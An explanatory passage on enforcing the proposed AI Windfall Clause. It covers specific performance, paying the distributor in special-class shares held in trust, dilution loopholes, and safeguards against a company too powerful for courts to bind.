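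The parties could also name specific performance as the main remedy. English judges decide for themselves when to grant it, so the term wouldn't bind them and would probably serve only to discourage a breach.

Paying in shares is the most promising of Bridge's ideas. The distributor could not buy shares in a private company elsewhere, so English courts often treat them as unique and are more willing to order the company to hand them over. Shares in a listed company are easy to buy, so the distributor would need a special class of shares. Creating one in England requires 75% of the votes cast by shareholders, unless the company's own rules differ. Bridge therefore advises persuading founders to provide for the shares before many outside investors arrive.

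A promise to issue shares later can still be broken. In *FHI Report*, O'Keefe says that feedback after publication favoured issuing shares at signing, when they are worth little, and holding them in trust. The shares would rank behind all others. With the shares already issued, the company could no longer keep the money just by doing nothing. To take away the distributor's stake, it would have to act against an existing shareholder, who could go to court to stop it.

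Giving the distributor shares would also prevent some ways of avoiding the payment. If the company gave its AI business to its shareholders, or a buyer paid them directly, the distributor could receive its part along with the other shareholders. The terms of the special class of shares would have to guarantee this, since shares that ranked last might otherwise get nothing. The company could still keep its profits and never declare a dividend.

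Exempting later investors from the cost would undo much of this protection. Another commenter on *FHI Report* imagines three founders who sign a Clause that applies only to profits on existing shares. They then sell exempt shares in successive funding rounds until the original shares make up about 1% of the company. This would shrink a payment of $488 billion to less than $5 billion, and the company could eliminate the rest by buying back the original shares.

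### A company too powerful to sue

All these remedies depend on courts that can make the company obey. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that a company with a windfall would be among the most powerful organisations in the world. It could hire the best lawyers and use its own AI to look for loopholes. At worst, it could bribe or threaten judges, witnesses and lawmakers.

Proposed safeguards include choosing courts that are stable and have wide reach, giving the distributor a stake in the company, and making the company pay the distributor's lawyers. It would help if the company paid into a legal fund in advance, because a right to recover costs after winning is little use to a distributor that can't afford to start a case. Another proposal is to give the distributor access to any AI that would help the company in court. But the distributor would then be relying on its opponent's system for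 advice, so it would want an independent one as well.

The company would itself need courts to protect its patents and enforce its contracts, and a judge could order the seizure of its bank accounts and data centres. This leverage works only while governments are willing and able to enforce judgments. They might not always be, which is a reason to transfer some shares or money early. A distributor whose shares are already in an independent trust, or that has already collected several years of payments, would lose less if the company later became able to ignore court orders.
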